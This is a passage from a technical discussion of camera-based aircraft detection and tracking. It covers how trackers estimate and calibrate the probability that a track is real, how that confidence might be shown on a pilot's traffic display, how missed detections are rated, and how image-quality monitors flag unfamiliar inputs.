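In the middle row, the isolated false alarms soon disappear, leaving aircraft and persistent false alarms in a ratio of 700 to 150. The share of aircraft can't rise above 0.82, however long the tracker waits. A tracker that treated the images as independent would show 0.9998 after ten of them. A faster camera would make this overconfidence worse, because it delivers more near-copies of the same image and the tracker would count each as new evidence.

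In a road-traffic example from *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019), a laser-based detector repeatedly mistook what seems to have been a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles for a vehicle, with a confidence of only about 0.15. Under simple assumptions, a tracker that treats four such detections as independent calculates a 0.998 probability that the vehicle exists. Independent false alarms would rarely occur four times in the same place, so the repetition outweighs the low confidence.

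Clouds can cause the same problem in the air. *A Novel Technique for Rejecting Non-Aircraft Artefacts* (2019) tested detection methods on 15 encounters in which a drone and a Cessna 172 flew near-collision courses. In one, the Cessna was visible from image 680 to image 800, but cloud had already produced a peak in the detection statistic just after image 100.

Motro and Ghosh's solution is to track false objects as well. The tracker gives each track a probability of being genuine and updates it using the detector's confidence and the object's behaviour over time. They assume that false vehicles rarely move and rarely persist when the viewing angle changes. They measured the effect with a standard accuracy score, which is 100% minus the misses, false alarms and identity mix-ups as a percentage of the true objects. On ten road scenes with 281 vehicles, tracking false objects raised the score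 from 81.4% to 86.6% with a strong detector, and from 60.6% to 74.7% with a simpler one.

Movement is a less reliable clue for a camera on an aircraft. Another aircraft on a steady collision course stays at nearly the same bearing, so it hardly moves across the image, much like a distant cloud. A tracker that treated detections as false because they stay still in the image could suppress the most dangerous traffic.

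Engineers can measure how often false alarms persist by counting, on labelled flights, how many are still there one, ten and fifty images later. If false alarms recur no more often than chance would predict, multiplying the odds across images is justified. Engineers should check this separately for conditions such as haze or low sun, where persistent errors are more likely.

### Counting detections or estimating existence

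The simplest confirmation rule requires m detections in the last n images. In *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025), a track must pass one such threshold to be accepted and a second to be confirmed, and only confirmed tracks reach the output. The tracker removes a track when its recent detections fall below a lower threshold.

Suppose a track passes if it has detections in at least three of five images. If the detector finds a real aircraft in 80% of images, its track passes with a probability of 0.94. A sporadic false alarm that appears in 20% of images passes with a probability of 0.06, but a persistent one that appears in 80% of images also passes with a probability of 0.94.

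Stricter rules for confirming a track remove more false tracks but delay the warning. *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid* (2019) tested a system that had to find the aircraft in a set number of successive images. In head-on encounters, requiring 16 images gave 48 false alarms per hour, and requiring 31 gave none. At an assumed 10 images per second and a closing speed of 100 metres per second, the 15 extra images would shorten the warning distance by 150 metres.

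The rate of 48 false alarms per hour also suggests that errors persist from one image to the next, because a false alarm with a 50% chance of recurring in each new image would last for 16 images only about once in 33,000.

Probabilistic trackers estimate the probability that a tracked object exists. *Controlled Tracking in Urban Terrain* (2018) models existence as a Markov chain, in which the probability that an object is still there depends only on the previous step. The tracker then updates this probability using the new measurements and the number of false ones expected nearby. In *The Integrated Probabilistic Data Association Filter Adapted to Lie Groups* (2021), the update depends on how many detections fall near the predicted position and where they fall. The tracker in *Domain-Knowledge-Aided Airborne Ground Moving Targets Tracking* (2023) confirms a track when its existence probability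 exceeds an upper limit and deletes it when the probability drops below a lower limit.

Counting detections wastes information because it treats three at 0.55 the same as three at 0.99. With even base odds and independent detections, the first three justify a probability of only 0.65, while the second three make the object almost certain. A counting rule also produces no probability to display. But it doesn't need calibrated confidences and is much easier to test. An engineer can measure what share of the tracks that pass are real and show the pilot that one figure for all of them.

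Computing a probability of existence is worth the extra work only if the assumptions behind it are roughly right. With the strong detector, Motro and Ghosh's probabilistic tracker scored 81.4% when it ignored persistent false alarms, slightly below the 82.5% of a rule-based tracker. It outscored the rule-based tracker only when it modelled those false alarms. Even then, the comparison is imperfect because the trackers also handled hidden objects differently.

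### Confirmed tracks are a different population

Calibration on all detections doesn't carry over to the display, because the pilot sees only confirmed tracks. Suppose the tracker applies the three-in-five rule to the objects behind 1,000 detections, each with a calibrated confidence of 0.7. If all the objects are isolated, it confirms about 659 of the 700 real aircraft and 17 of the 300 false alarms, so about 97% of the confirmed tracks are real. A display that repeats the 0.7 from the latest image greatly understates the odds that a confirmed track is real.

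If half of the false alarms persist, the tracker confirms about 150 false objects, and 81% of the confirmed tracks are real. The correct confidence for a track built from detections scored 0.7 therefore depends on how often false alarms persist across images, which a single-image reliability diagram doesn't show.

Selecting which tracks to display does no harm if the selection uses only evidence that the displayed probability already includes. If a track's probability of existence correctly reflects its whole history, hiding every track below 0.9 doesn't change what 0.95 means for the tracks that remain. The problem arises when the tracker selects on the history but displays a number from one image.

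*Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* tested track-level calibration on road-traffic videos with five images per second, using half of the 200 sequences for fitting. With uncorrected detections, the tracks were overconfident at every confidence level, and their calibration error (ECE) was 0.174. Calibrating the detector lowered the ECE to between 0.070 and 0.083, depending on the method, but an error of that size would still be noticeable on a display. Part of the remaining error may come from detector mistakes that persist across images, because the tracker treated successive detections as independent.

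The correction also changed which tracks counted as real at a fixed threshold of 0.5. False tracks fell from 3.06 per image to between 1.41 and 1.64, while missed objects rose from 3.16 to between 3.88 and 4.25. That could be a bad trade for traffic detection, though a lower threshold might recover some of the missed objects.

Engineers also have to decide whether to count each track once or every time it appears. Suppose that 90 real tracks last 60 seconds each and 10 false ones last 6 seconds each. Then 90% of the tracks are real, but at a random moment 98.9% of the markers on the display are. The road-traffic test counted tracks in every image, which gives long tracks more weight. A pilot who has to react to a new marker needs the 90% figure, so it makes sense to check calibration separately for new and old tracks. Engineers can then correct the track confidences with the methods used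 for single detections, fitting the correction on some flights and checking it on others.

"Probability of track" can be confused with the confidence of a track. *AirTrack* (2022), which describes a camera-based detection system for aircraft, cites an industry standard that requires this probability to exceed 95% at a given distance. The term appears to mean the chance that the system is tracking an aircraft that is there. The confidence beside a track should instead be the chance that the track is a real aircraft. A system that tracks 95 of 100 aircraft could also produce 95 false tracks, in which case only half of its tracks would be real.

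### Confidence during extrapolation

Cima and colleagues give two reasons for extrapolating a track. The network may run less often than the system sends out tracks, or it may have missed the object in some images. The track list marks the track as "extrapolated" in both cases, but they should affect the confidence differently.

If the network hasn't processed a new image yet, there is no new evidence, so the probability of existence should stay almost the same, with a small reduction for the chance that the object has left the field of view. If the network has processed an image and found nothing where the aircraft should be, the probability should fall.

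For example, suppose a track has a 0.95 probability of being a real aircraft, or odds of 19 to 1. The detector misses a real aircraft in 20% of images, and a false object gives no detection in 80%. Each independent miss divides the odds by four, so the probability falls to 0.83, 0.54 and 0.23 after one, two and three misses. A display that kept showing 0.95 from the last detection would greatly overstate the probability by the third miss.

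But misses can persist too, for instance while an aircraft is in front of dark terrain. Motro and Ghosh describe a distant car that their detector lost for three images and then found again. If the detector misses 5% of objects, independently in each image, the car's existence probability falls from 0.999 to 0.11 after three misses. When they assumed that misses tend to come in runs, it fell only to 0.875. A tracker that deletes tracks below 0.3, like the one in the road-traffic test, would drop the car if it treated misses as independent. If the same happened with an aircraft, the next detection would start a new tentative track, which a pilot wouldn't see until the tracker confirmed it.

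The uncertainty about position should grow in either case. Suppose the errors in position and speed are independent, with standard deviations of 30 metres and 10 metres per second. After 4 seconds without a detection, the standard deviation of the position is √(30² + (4 × 10)²) = 50 metres if the other aircraft flies straight. If it turns, the error can be much larger. Engineers should therefore draw a separate reliability diagram for extrapolated points and check whether the position intervals still contain the aircraft as often as they should.

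### Existence, category and position

A single confidence value can't describe everything that is uncertain about a track. The probability that something is there, the probability of each possible category and the uncertainty of the position can move in different directions over time.

A tracker that uses category confidence as the probability that an object exists can assign a low probability to a clearly visible aircraft. Suppose the joint report's example, a tie at 0.45 between fixed-wing and rotorcraft, occurs in three independent images, and the odds that an object is present start out even. If the tracker uses 0.9, the sum of the two scores, the probability of existence rises to 0.999. If it uses only the top score of 0.45, the probability falls to 0.35. The category is still tied, and the tracker should report that separately.

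Position needs its own measure of uncertainty. *UTrack* (2024) points out that a calibrated confidence gives the tracker no variance for the box. UTrack estimates this variance from the overlapping boxes that a detector produces for one object before the software removes the duplicates. If the boxes are widely scattered, the tracker gives the measured position less weight.

The road-traffic test supports keeping the measures separate. Correcting the position uncertainties left the ECE for existence between 0.173 and 0.188, compared with 0.174 before. Correcting the detection confidences more than halved that error but slightly worsened the calibration of the position uncertainties.

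The measures still affect each other through association. One method for correcting the position uncertainties reduced their calibration error from 0.107 to 0.073, but tracking accuracy fell from 36.8% to 34.9%. The corrected uncertainties were narrower, so the tracker probably rejected more detections that belonged to existing tracks. Each rejected detection counts as a miss and lowers the probability that the object exists. Engineers therefore need to recheck the calibration of the existence probability whenever they change how the tracker handles position.

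## Showing confidence over the image and along tracks

Once a tracker has estimated how likely a track is to be a real aircraft, a designer has to decide how to show this to the pilot. Cima and colleagues make three brief suggestions. The display could draw confidences over the camera image. It could mark each point along a track as detected or extrapolated and show its confidence, for example by colour. It could also show a zoomed-in picture of the target so that the pilot can check the detection by eye.

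They don't specify a colour scale, a number of levels or a layout. Their two screenshots show the camera image with an enlarged picture of a target, but both come from an internal demonstration interface, which they note is not a proposed display for crews.

It would be better to colour each point on a track by the track's probability of existence at that moment than by the confidence of its own detection, which could mislead a pilot. Ten independent detections at 0.7 can make a track almost certain, but if the colours showed detection confidence, all ten points would look doubtful. Colouring by the track's probability would also let the pilot see whether it has been rising or falling, which a single value can't show.

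### Numbers and words

A pilot can read a percentage without a legend, but its digits can suggest false precision. In *Reducing Object Detection Uncertainty from RGB and Thermal Data for UAV Outdoor Surveillance* (2023), a search drone's thermal camera picked up a possible victim with a confidence of 31.75%, which rose to 83.33% when the drone flew closer. To show that 83.33% is right to the last digit, engineers would need over 200 million independent detections. They would need about 5,300 to establish it within one percentage point, and about 210 to establish it within five. For large aeroplanes, CS 25.1302, which appears in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, requires crew information to have a "resolution and precision appropriate to the task". A pilot deciding whether to look out or turn needs no more than "80%" or "8 in 10".

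Traffic displays usually give relative altitude in hundreds of feet, so a pilot in a hurry could mistake a confidence value shown as a bare "55" beside a symbol for 5,500 feet. Pilots also have to read numbers one at a time, so finding the least certain of eight tracks can take eight readings.

Words such as "possible" and "probable" avoid false precision, but *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support* (Chung and Wark, 2016), a review for the Australian military, cautions that people may ignore them or find that they add mental work. One pilot may also take "probable" to mean 60% and another 90%, and engineers can't test whether the word is calibrated until they define it as a range of probabilities.

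How finely a display divides the confidence scale may matter more than whether it uses numbers or another format. *Displaying uncertainty* reports few differences in performance between formats, but participants did better with more specific information. In a further experiment, participants gave very similar descriptions of the probabilities each display stood for across three formats. Most of these results may not hold in a cockpit, where the pilot is also flying.

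### Colour and the alert rules

Engineers like to show uncertainty with colour, which is quick to see. The illustrations in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors* (2021) have yellow boxes where the object's category is fairly certain, orange where it is less certain and red where it is very uncertain. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) describes a study in which people correct boxes on 15 driving images with the help of a colour bar that runs from blue for low uncertainty to red for high.

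In a cockpit, both schemes would show the least certain detections in the colour used for the most urgent alerts. EASA's *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility* includes the alerting rule for large aeroplanes, CS 25.1322, which sorts alerts by how quickly the crew must respond.

| Alert | What the crew must do | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice and respond immediately | Red |
| Caution | Notice immediately and respond afterwards | Amber or yellow |
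| Advisory | Notice, and perhaps respond later | Any except red or green |

Green usually means that everything is normal, so it is unsuitable for advisories and would also be a bad choice for a box around a high-confidence aircraft on a collision course. Designers can't use yellow and amber as separate levels either, since EASA decided in *CRD to NPA 2009-12* (2011) that the two are too similar to have different meanings.

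CS-25 covers large aeroplanes, while the joint report's system is meant for small aeroplanes, helicopters and electric aircraft that take off vertically. But the colour convention is widespread. In the United States, the FAA (2022) gives the same three colour rules, and the US Department of Transportation (DOT, 2013) requires red for graphics that show time-critical warnings, which can include a collision avoidance system's instructions. For sailplanes, the British CAA's *CS 22 1322 Warning, caution and advisory lights* assigns red to warnings and amber to cautions.

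EASA allows red, amber and yellow for a few purposes other than alerts, such as showing severe weather on a radar display or high terrain nearby. The developer has to show an operational need, and the extra use must not make crews less sensitive to alerts. That need would be hard to show for detection confidences, because a designer can display them without these colors.

Even without these rules, using colour to show confidence would conflict with showing urgency. Suppose one aircraft is ten seconds from a collision and is detected with a confidence of 0.6, while another is far away and is detected with a confidence of 0.99. If the strongest colour marks the highest confidence, it draws the pilot's eye to the distant aircraft. It is better to keep colour for urgency and show confidence with another feature of the symbol.

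A designer who still wants a colour scale could use light and dark shades of one neutral colour. Chung and Wark describe an experiment in which people chose sites for a conservation area and an airport on a map. Shading by uncertainty improved their choices for the conservation area, the easier task, but not for the airport. Colour saturation, or vividness, did poorly in this and several other studies, although users in one of them preferred it. Shading also has no natural direction, so a pilot would have to learn whether lighter means more or less certain. Lighter meant more certain in the site experiment but less certain in an urban growth model that Chung and Wark describe. In the study with the blue-to-red bar, participants received instructions on the colours and had to pass a comprehension check before taking part.

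### Faded and degraded symbols

A degraded symbol loses detail as the system becomes less certain. In *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task* (2002), Finger and Bisantz first tested whether people understand such symbols without numbers. Participants could sort, order and rank the icons in five sets, each showing different levels of uncertainty. A second experiment used three of these sets on a simulated radar screen, where participants had to identify contacts as hostile or friendly. They saw degraded icons, degraded icons with probabilities, or normal icons with probabilities.

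Participants who saw only degraded icons did better than the other groups on some measures and equally well on the rest. Chung and Wark suggest that the added numbers may have caused information overload. The result is encouraging for a display without numbers, but the task differs from traffic detection. Some of the icons blended a hostile and a friendly symbol, with 13 steps between the two. The main uncertainty in traffic detection is whether anything is there, and there is no symbol for "nothing" to blend with.

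Degrading the symbol would be better suited to showing doubt about the category. In the earlier example of a tie between fixed-wing and rotorcraft, the display could replace the detailed symbol with a plain "aircraft" symbol but keep the outline strong, because the system's confidence that something is there is 90%.

A later experiment tested fading instead of degradation. Bisantz, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task*, had participants play a game in which they decided whether to destroy moving objects before they reached a city. The objects were either missiles or harmless birds and planes. There were three ways of drawing them:

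- a solid icon for the most likely class
- an icon for the most likely class that was more or less transparent depending on the uncertainty
- an icon whose transparency represented the probability that the object was a missile.

Participants performed best in a fourth condition, which let them switch between the three. Adding numbers to the icons had little effect. Switching is practical for a drone operator with time to inspect a contact, but a pilot with 15 seconds to avoid a collision shouldn't have to choose a display mode first.

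The second and third designs raise the earlier question of which statement a confidence refers to. If the system is certain that an object is a bird, the second design shows a solid icon and the third shows a very faint one.

The evidence from a cockpit setting is less favourable. In *Visualising uncertainty in aircraft cockpits*, Kolbeinsson (2013) had participants fly a simulator while reading the uncertainty shown by icons. Two sets of degraded icons came from earlier research, and a new set changed in shape and colour. Participants read the new set much more accurately and were slightly more confident in their readings. Readings of the degraded icons varied more, and errors increased when there was no time pressure or distraction, contrary to what one might expect. Because the new icons also changed colour, their advantage can't be credited to shape alone. But the experiment is closer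 to a pilot's task than the radar study, and it gives designers a reason to prefer distinct shapes to gradual degradation.

Fading has two further drawbacks for traffic. The first is that a faded symbol's visibility depends on the background. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a white symbol drawn at 40% opacity over dark terrain at 0.2 has a brightness of 0.52, which is 0.32 above the background. Over bright cloud at 0.8, its brightness is 0.88, only 0.08 above the background. The difference is four times as large over the terrain, even though the confidence is the same.

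A faint symbol is also easy to overlook. By the earlier cost rule, even a doubtful detection is worth a look. Fading hides the detections for which looking out is most useful, since the pilot would take a solid symbol seriously anyway. Pilots may also misread a faded symbol. MacEachren (2012) draws on semiotics, the study of signs, which separates a symbol from the meaning a reader gives it. If a designer fades a symbol to express doubt, a pilot may think the aircraft is far away or the information is old.

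### Outlines, regions and heat maps

Line style works well for distinguishing two states. A solid outline for a detected point and a dashed one for an extrapolated point are easy to tell apart, even on a single-colour display. Line style is poor for showing a scale, because few people could distinguish four densities of dashes on a small symbol at a glance. Dashes may also have another meaning on the same map, such as a planned route, so designers need to check for conflicts.

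An extrapolated point needs a circle around it as well as a dashed outline, because its position is uncertain too. In the earlier example, the standard deviation of the position grew to 50 metres after four seconds without a detection. From 1,000 metres away, a circle with a radius of two standard deviations spans about 11 degrees of the view. The circle shows the pilot how much of the sky to search, whereas a small, sharp symbol at its centre suggests that the aircraft is exactly there.

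Chung and Wark report an air defence experiment by Riveiro and colleagues that tested a display of this kind. Semi-transparent circles showed how uncertain each target's position was, and line thickness showed the accuracy of values such as altitude. Twenty-two experienced air traffic operators, split into groups with and without the display, had 119 targets to identify. The group with the display needed significantly fewer attempts to reach a final identification and identified more hostile and suspect targets. The experiment supports showing uncertainty about position and altitude, but it didn't test showing how confident the system is that a target exists.

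A heat map colours every part of the image by a value. *Incorporating Data Uncertainty in Object Tracking Algorithms* (2021) includes one from a Boeing test aircraft. The display has three windows for one target aircraft: the camera image, a mask of the pixels the network assigned to that aircraft with the track's box over it, and a heat map of the network's uncertainty at each pixel. Engineers can use this display to find where a network performs poorly, but a pilot would have to compare three pictures to learn about one aircraft.

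People can read probabilities from shading reasonably well. In *Cognitive Model for Probability Density Distribution Uncertainty Visualization*, participants estimated the probability that each test point in an area of varying brightness was a camouflaged enemy target. The results supported using brightness to show probability, so shading could suit the search circle around an extrapolated point. Shading the whole camera image is riskier, because it can cover the aircraft the pilot is looking for, and a large bright patch can look like a large or close object. This could also show candidates below the detection threshold, but it would add clutter.

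### The picture of the target

Cima and colleagues call a zoomed-in picture of an aircraft a "clear proof of a correct detection", which is true if the picture has enough detail. If the camera's 4,290-pixel-wide image covers 90 degrees, an aircraft with a wingspan of 10 metres is about 27 pixels wide at 1,000 metres, 14 at 2,000 metres and 5 at 5,000 metres. A pilot can probably make out wings at 27 pixels, but at 5 pixels the aircraft is a smudge, and enlarging it adds no information. Software that sharpens or smooths the picture could make a smudge look like an aeroplane.

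Within its useful range, the picture lets the pilot check a detection without relying on the network's training or calibration, which a confidence can't do. The pilot may immediately reject a persistent false alarm, such as the traffic cones that one detector labelled as helicopters, even if the tracker gives it a very high confidence. But the pilot and the network rely on the same camera, so glare or a dirty lens can mislead both. Looking out of the window is a more independent check, and the picture can show the pilot what to look for.

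Studying the picture takes time and keeps the pilot's eyes inside the cockpit. With five tracks on the display, five pictures would take up a lot of space, so it seems sensible to show only the one for the most urgent track. Cima and colleagues treat the picture purely as an aid and expect crews to be able to respond properly without it. The picture can't help with a missed aircraft, because there is no detection to enlarge.

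A drone operator can often get a better image by sending the drone closer, as in the search for the victim. The second image, in which a person may be plainly visible, is more useful to the operator than the rise from 31.75% to 83.33%.

### Room on the display

The pilot's traffic display already has TCAS symbols, and the camera's tracks need different ones. Cima and colleagues give an example with three urgency levels for each source (normal, caution and warning), which makes six symbols. Adding three confidence levels and the distinction between detected and extrapolated tracks would turn the three camera symbols into 18, for a total of 21, which is too many to expect pilots to learn.

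A designer can leave out distinctions that don't affect what the pilot does. If a warning means "turn now" at any displayed confidence, the warning symbol needs no confidence levels. The display also needs a rule for an aircraft that both the camera and TCAS have found. The joint report's design merges the camera tracks with the TCAS data before display, and a transponder signal from the same position is strong evidence that the aircraft is real. Showing the camera's confidence of 0.55 beside it would give the pilot a reason to doubt a confirmed aircraft.

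In its guidance on CS 25.1302, EASA treats the number of pieces of information on a display as a possible sign of complexity, and expects features that are both new and complex to need closer scrutiny in certification. It also requires that crews be able to use information in a way that fits the urgency and duration of their task, which for a traffic conflict means in a glance or two.

Chung and Wark cite an experiment in which participants made worse decisions with more detailed information but rated their own performance as better. Asking pilots which display they prefer is therefore not a good way to choose one.

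Boxes can add clutter as well. De Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert (2024), in *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?*, had people count objects in images with the help of a detector's boxes. Badly placed boxes had no significant effect on accuracy or trust, while false alarms and misses affected both. People counted better when each object was marked with a dot at its centre than with a box around it. An operator counting boats from a drone may therefore do better with dots, although a dot leaves less room to show a confidence.

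Sunlight further limits how confidence can be shown, because it washes out small differences in shade or transparency. The joint report's system operates from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset, so its display has to work in bright light. Under EASA's guidance on alerts, developers should check that people can tell the colours apart in the expected lighting, and the final check may need production hardware. It would make sense to test confidence levels the same way, with pilots of varied backgrounds.

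Most head-up displays, which project symbols into the pilot's view through the windscreen, use a single colour. EASA suggests distinguishing alerts on them by shape, position, texture, brightness and size, as well as by outline boxes and flashing. A displayed confidence has to share these visual cues with the alerts. EASA also says that alerts should not obstruct the view outside, and the same should hold for a confidence.

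### One track at three moments

An invented encounter shows how the formats compare. Another aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan approaches at 100 metres per second. The system first displays it at 2,000 metres with a probability of 0.55. Ten seconds later, at 1,000 metres, the probability is 0.9. In the next second the detector finds nothing, and the tracker extrapolates. If one miss divides the odds by four, as in the earlier example, they fall from 9:1 to 2.25:1, a probability of 0.69. The three-level display shows "low" for probabilities below 0.5, "medium" from 0.5 to 0.8 and "high" above 0.8.

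| Moment | Bare number | Three levels | With target picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 metres, detected | 55% | Medium, solid outline | A shape 14 pixels wide, perhaps a bird |
| 1,000 metres, detected | 90% | High, solid outline | A shape 27 pixels wide, with wings |
| 900 metres, extrapolated | 69% | Medium, dashed outline | The previous picture, now a second old |

With the bare number, the pilot can see that the probability has fallen but not that the latest position is a prediction.

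With three levels, the dashed outline is necessary. Without it, the symbol would look the same in the first and third rows, although the aircraft is 20 seconds away in one and 9 in the other. A pilot could also think the drop from "high" to "medium" means the danger is passing, when it only means that the detector missed the aircraft in one image.

The picture helps most in the third row. A pilot who has seen wings may be 99.9% sure that the object is an aircraft, and one missed image would lower that only to 99.6%, because what the object is doesn't change between images. The tracker has only the confidences, so its estimate falls to 69%. The display should still show the picture's age, because a pilot might otherwise assume that the view is live and the system is still detecting the aircraft. The picture helps least at 2,000 metres, when the pilot has the most time to act.

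### Where to cut the levels

Levels are useful if they match different actions. In the earlier example with penalties for looking, turning and failing to avoid an aircraft, turning became the better choice above about 0.49. With those penalties, the boundary at 0.5 is in about the right place, but the one at 0.8 is unnecessary because the pilot should turn at both 0.55 and 0.9. Different penalties would move the boundary, so the designer should start from the operator's procedures rather than divide the scale into equal parts. *Displaying uncertainty* found better results with more specific information, which is a reason to test a finer scale too, especially for drone operators, who may want to rank many detections.

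Any boundary between levels exaggerates some differences and hides others. Tracks at 0.79 and 0.81 look different, while tracks at 0.51 and 0.79 look the same. The meaning of a level also depends on the mix of tracks in it. If "medium" contains 300 tracks at 0.55 and 100 at 0.75, 60% are real. With 100 at 0.55 and 300 at 0.75, 70% are real. A legend reading "about two in three" would be roughly right in both cases, but one reading "70%" would be wrong in the first.

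Boundaries can also cause flicker. Suppose the display updates once per second and a track's probability runs 0.78, 0.82, 0.79, 0.81, 0.78, 0.82. With a boundary at 0.8, the symbol changes five times in five seconds, although the evidence has hardly changed. The changes attract the pilot's attention and on some displays could look like a flashing alert. Chung and Wark's review suggests that movement is a poor way to convey uncertainty. In one study, people were more confident in their estimates of uncertainty when they compared two still images side by side than when the images alternated four times a second. Other studies found animated displays less effective than still ones.

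The usual remedy is to use two boundaries, so that the symbol changes to "high" only when the probability rises above 0.85, and back to "medium" only when it falls below 0.75. The track in the example then stays at "medium" throughout. But a track at 0.8 can now have either symbol, depending on its earlier probability. Averaging the probability over several seconds also reduces flicker, but it delays the display of real changes.

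Both remedies change what the levels mean, so testing the tracker's probabilities is not enough. Engineers should record which symbol the display showed at each moment and count how often each symbol marked a real aircraft. They should do this separately for conditions such as haze, where the boundary may need to move.

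## Missed aircraft and images unlike the training data

All of these display formats show a confidence only for aircraft the system has detected. If the system misses an aircraft, there is no symbol to colour, fade or label. The display looks the same whether the sky is clear or an undetected glider is approaching, so even perfectly calibrated confidences don't protect the pilot from missed detections, which may be the more dangerous error.

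### What an empty display means

Cima and colleagues describe the detector as having detected, in each part of the image, either an object, with a category and a confidence, or nothing, also "with a given confidence". A pilot can confirm a detection by looking at an enlarged picture of the target. A picture of empty sky is much weaker evidence that no aircraft is there, because the aircraft may be too faint to see. Cima and colleagues therefore suggest that explaining why a detector found nothing may be harder than explaining a detection.

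Engineers can still use the miss rate and the amount of traffic to calculate how likely an aircraft is to be present when the display is empty. In this invented example, the detector never gives false alarms.

| Situation | Chance that an aircraft is in view | Share of aircraft missed | Chance of an aircraft when the display is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet area, clear air | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |
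| Busy airfield, clear air | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| Busy airfield, haze | 30% | 60% | 20% |

If ignoring an aircraft is 20 times as bad as looking needlessly, the earlier rule makes a look worthwhile when the chance that an aircraft is there exceeds about 5%. The pilot should therefore look out near the busy airfield even though the display is empty. The confidences of the detected aircraft provide neither of the numbers needed for this calculation.

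### A map of what fell below the threshold

An empty display would be more informative if it showed where the detector's confidence came closest to the detection threshold. Cima and colleagues suggest this for parts of the image with no object and no detection. In flight, nobody knows whether a part with no detection is empty or contains a missed aircraft, so the display would have to show both in the same way.

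In this context, they say that confidences can be displayed over the image "using only the system outputs". Their list of system outputs contains the current tracks and a status message, which aren't enough to produce such a confidence map. A candidate below the threshold is discarded before it can start a track, and they state that tentative tracks "are not part of the outputs". They may have meant the outputs of the neural network, which do include a confidence for every box. Either way, a developer who wants the map has to add an output to the system.

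The new output could be small, such as the highest confidence in each of the 54 tiles. But that number would understate the chance that a tile contains an aircraft. If a tile has ten independent candidates, each with a calibrated confidence of 0.05, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Engineers would need to separately calibrate the probability that a tile contains an aircraft.

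The map would also reveal only some of the misses.

| Why the pilot sees no symbol | Would the map help? |
|---|---|
| The aircraft is outside the system's field of view, which is 220 degrees wide | No |
| The network produced no candidate for it | No |
| The candidate's confidence was below the threshold | Yes |
| The tracker has not yet confirmed the track | Yes, if the map includes tentative tracks |

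The benefit has to be weighed against the extra false alarms. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates in 100 hours, a threshold of 0.45 discards 200 candidates with a confidence of 0.3 (60 of them real) and 500 with a confidence of 0.05 (25 of them real). Mapping all 700 would add seven marks per hour, and about one in eight would be an aircraft.

Most of that benefit comes from the candidates at 0.3. If they are worth a pilot's attention, the designer should lower the threshold and display them as ordinary tracks, with a position and a time to collision. The map would then add only the candidates at 0.05, which are a poor use of a pilot's attention because 19 out of 20 are false.

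A very low threshold can produce many false detections. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) reports about 16,500 false detections at a threshold of 0.001, in drone recordings with 28,017 true boxes. The ratio of false detections to true boxes would probably be higher in ordinary flight, where most images contain no aircraft.

The map is more useful to engineers and accident investigators, and Cima and colleagues may have had them in mind, since they discuss explanations for pilots only afterwards. After a near miss, a recording could show whether the network gave the other aircraft a confidence of 0.4 or produced no candidate. A lower threshold might have helped if the confidence was 0.4, but if there was no candidate, the developer should look at the camera and the training data.

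### How serious a miss is

The joint report's failure table for the pilot advisory use covers failures of the whole system. A threat here means another aircraft on a collision course.

| Failure | Rating |
|---|---|
| The system stops or gives wrong tracks, and warns the crew | Minor |
| The same without a warning, and there is no threat | Major |
| The same without a warning, and there is a threat | Hazardous |
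| Tracks are missing from the display or shown incorrectly | Major |
| The system keeps running below 300 feet, where ground traffic can cause false alerts | Major |
| The picture of the target is missing or wrong | Minor |

The table does not cover a working system that misses one aircraft. For the pilot, such a miss is much like an unannounced failure with a threat present, because an aircraft is approaching and the system gives no symbol or warning. It therefore seems right to rate the miss as hazardous. But aviation rules require hazardous failures to be very rare, and detectors routinely miss objects. The safety case has to rely on the pilot finding the aircraft by eye, especially since Cima and colleagues assume no help from air traffic control.

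The ratings therefore depend heavily on Cima and colleagues' assumption that crews stay as alert as they were without the system. If crews look out less, as people using other automated aids sometimes do, the ratings are too mild. A pilot who had stopped looking out would be in nearly the same position as the flight computer, for which they rate an unannounced failure as catastrophic when a threat is present.

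The Minor rating for a wrong picture is also doubtful because it assumes that the picture doesn't affect the crew's decisions about avoiding traffic. But Cima and colleagues recommend the picture as proof of a correct detection, so a pilot might dismiss a real aircraft if the system sends a picture of the wrong patch of sky. The table has no entry for a correct track with a wrong confidence, and a developer who displays confidences should add one.

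### Why confidences fail on unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution input is an image unlike those used to train and test the detector. It might show thick smoke or a type of aircraft missing from the training data, or it might be taken through a damaged lens. The detector can miss objects in such images, and its confidences may not match how often its detections are correct, even if they did in testing.

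In the earlier softmax example, doubling the raw scores raised the confidence from 0.67 to 0.87. An unusual reflection could have the same effect if it triggered the same features twice as strongly as anything in training, even though the network was never trained on such an image. Calibration can't correct this, because it adjusts every 0.87 in the same way, regardless of the image. The tests on other image collections showed that a correction that works well on familiar images can make calibration worse on new ones.

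Valentin and colleagues likewise expect their runway detector's uncertainties to be calibrated only on images to which the network generalises well, and warn that the network may be highly confident and badly wrong on others. Because unfamiliar images may not produce low confidence, the system needs a separate monitor to detect them.

### How the monitors work

The simplest monitors compare altitude, speed, location and time of day with the limits for which the developer designed the detector. Others measure the image itself. Cima and colleagues suggest these properties:

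- **Brightness** is the average intensity of the pixels. A very high or low value suggests over- or underexposure.
- **Contrast** is the standard deviation of the intensities. A low value can mean that aircraft hardly stand out from the background.
- **Entropy** measures how irregular the pixel values are, which indicates how much texture the image contains.

The average brightness of an image can hide a local problem. If the sun fills a fifth of the image with a brightness of 0.99, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rest has a brightness of 0.5, the average is 0.6. That looks normal, but an aircraft near the sun wouldn't be visible. Cima and colleagues therefore recommend measuring parts of the image separately. They also caution that software can brighten a dark image to a normal level without restoring the lost detail, so it's sensible to measure brightness before the software adjusts it.

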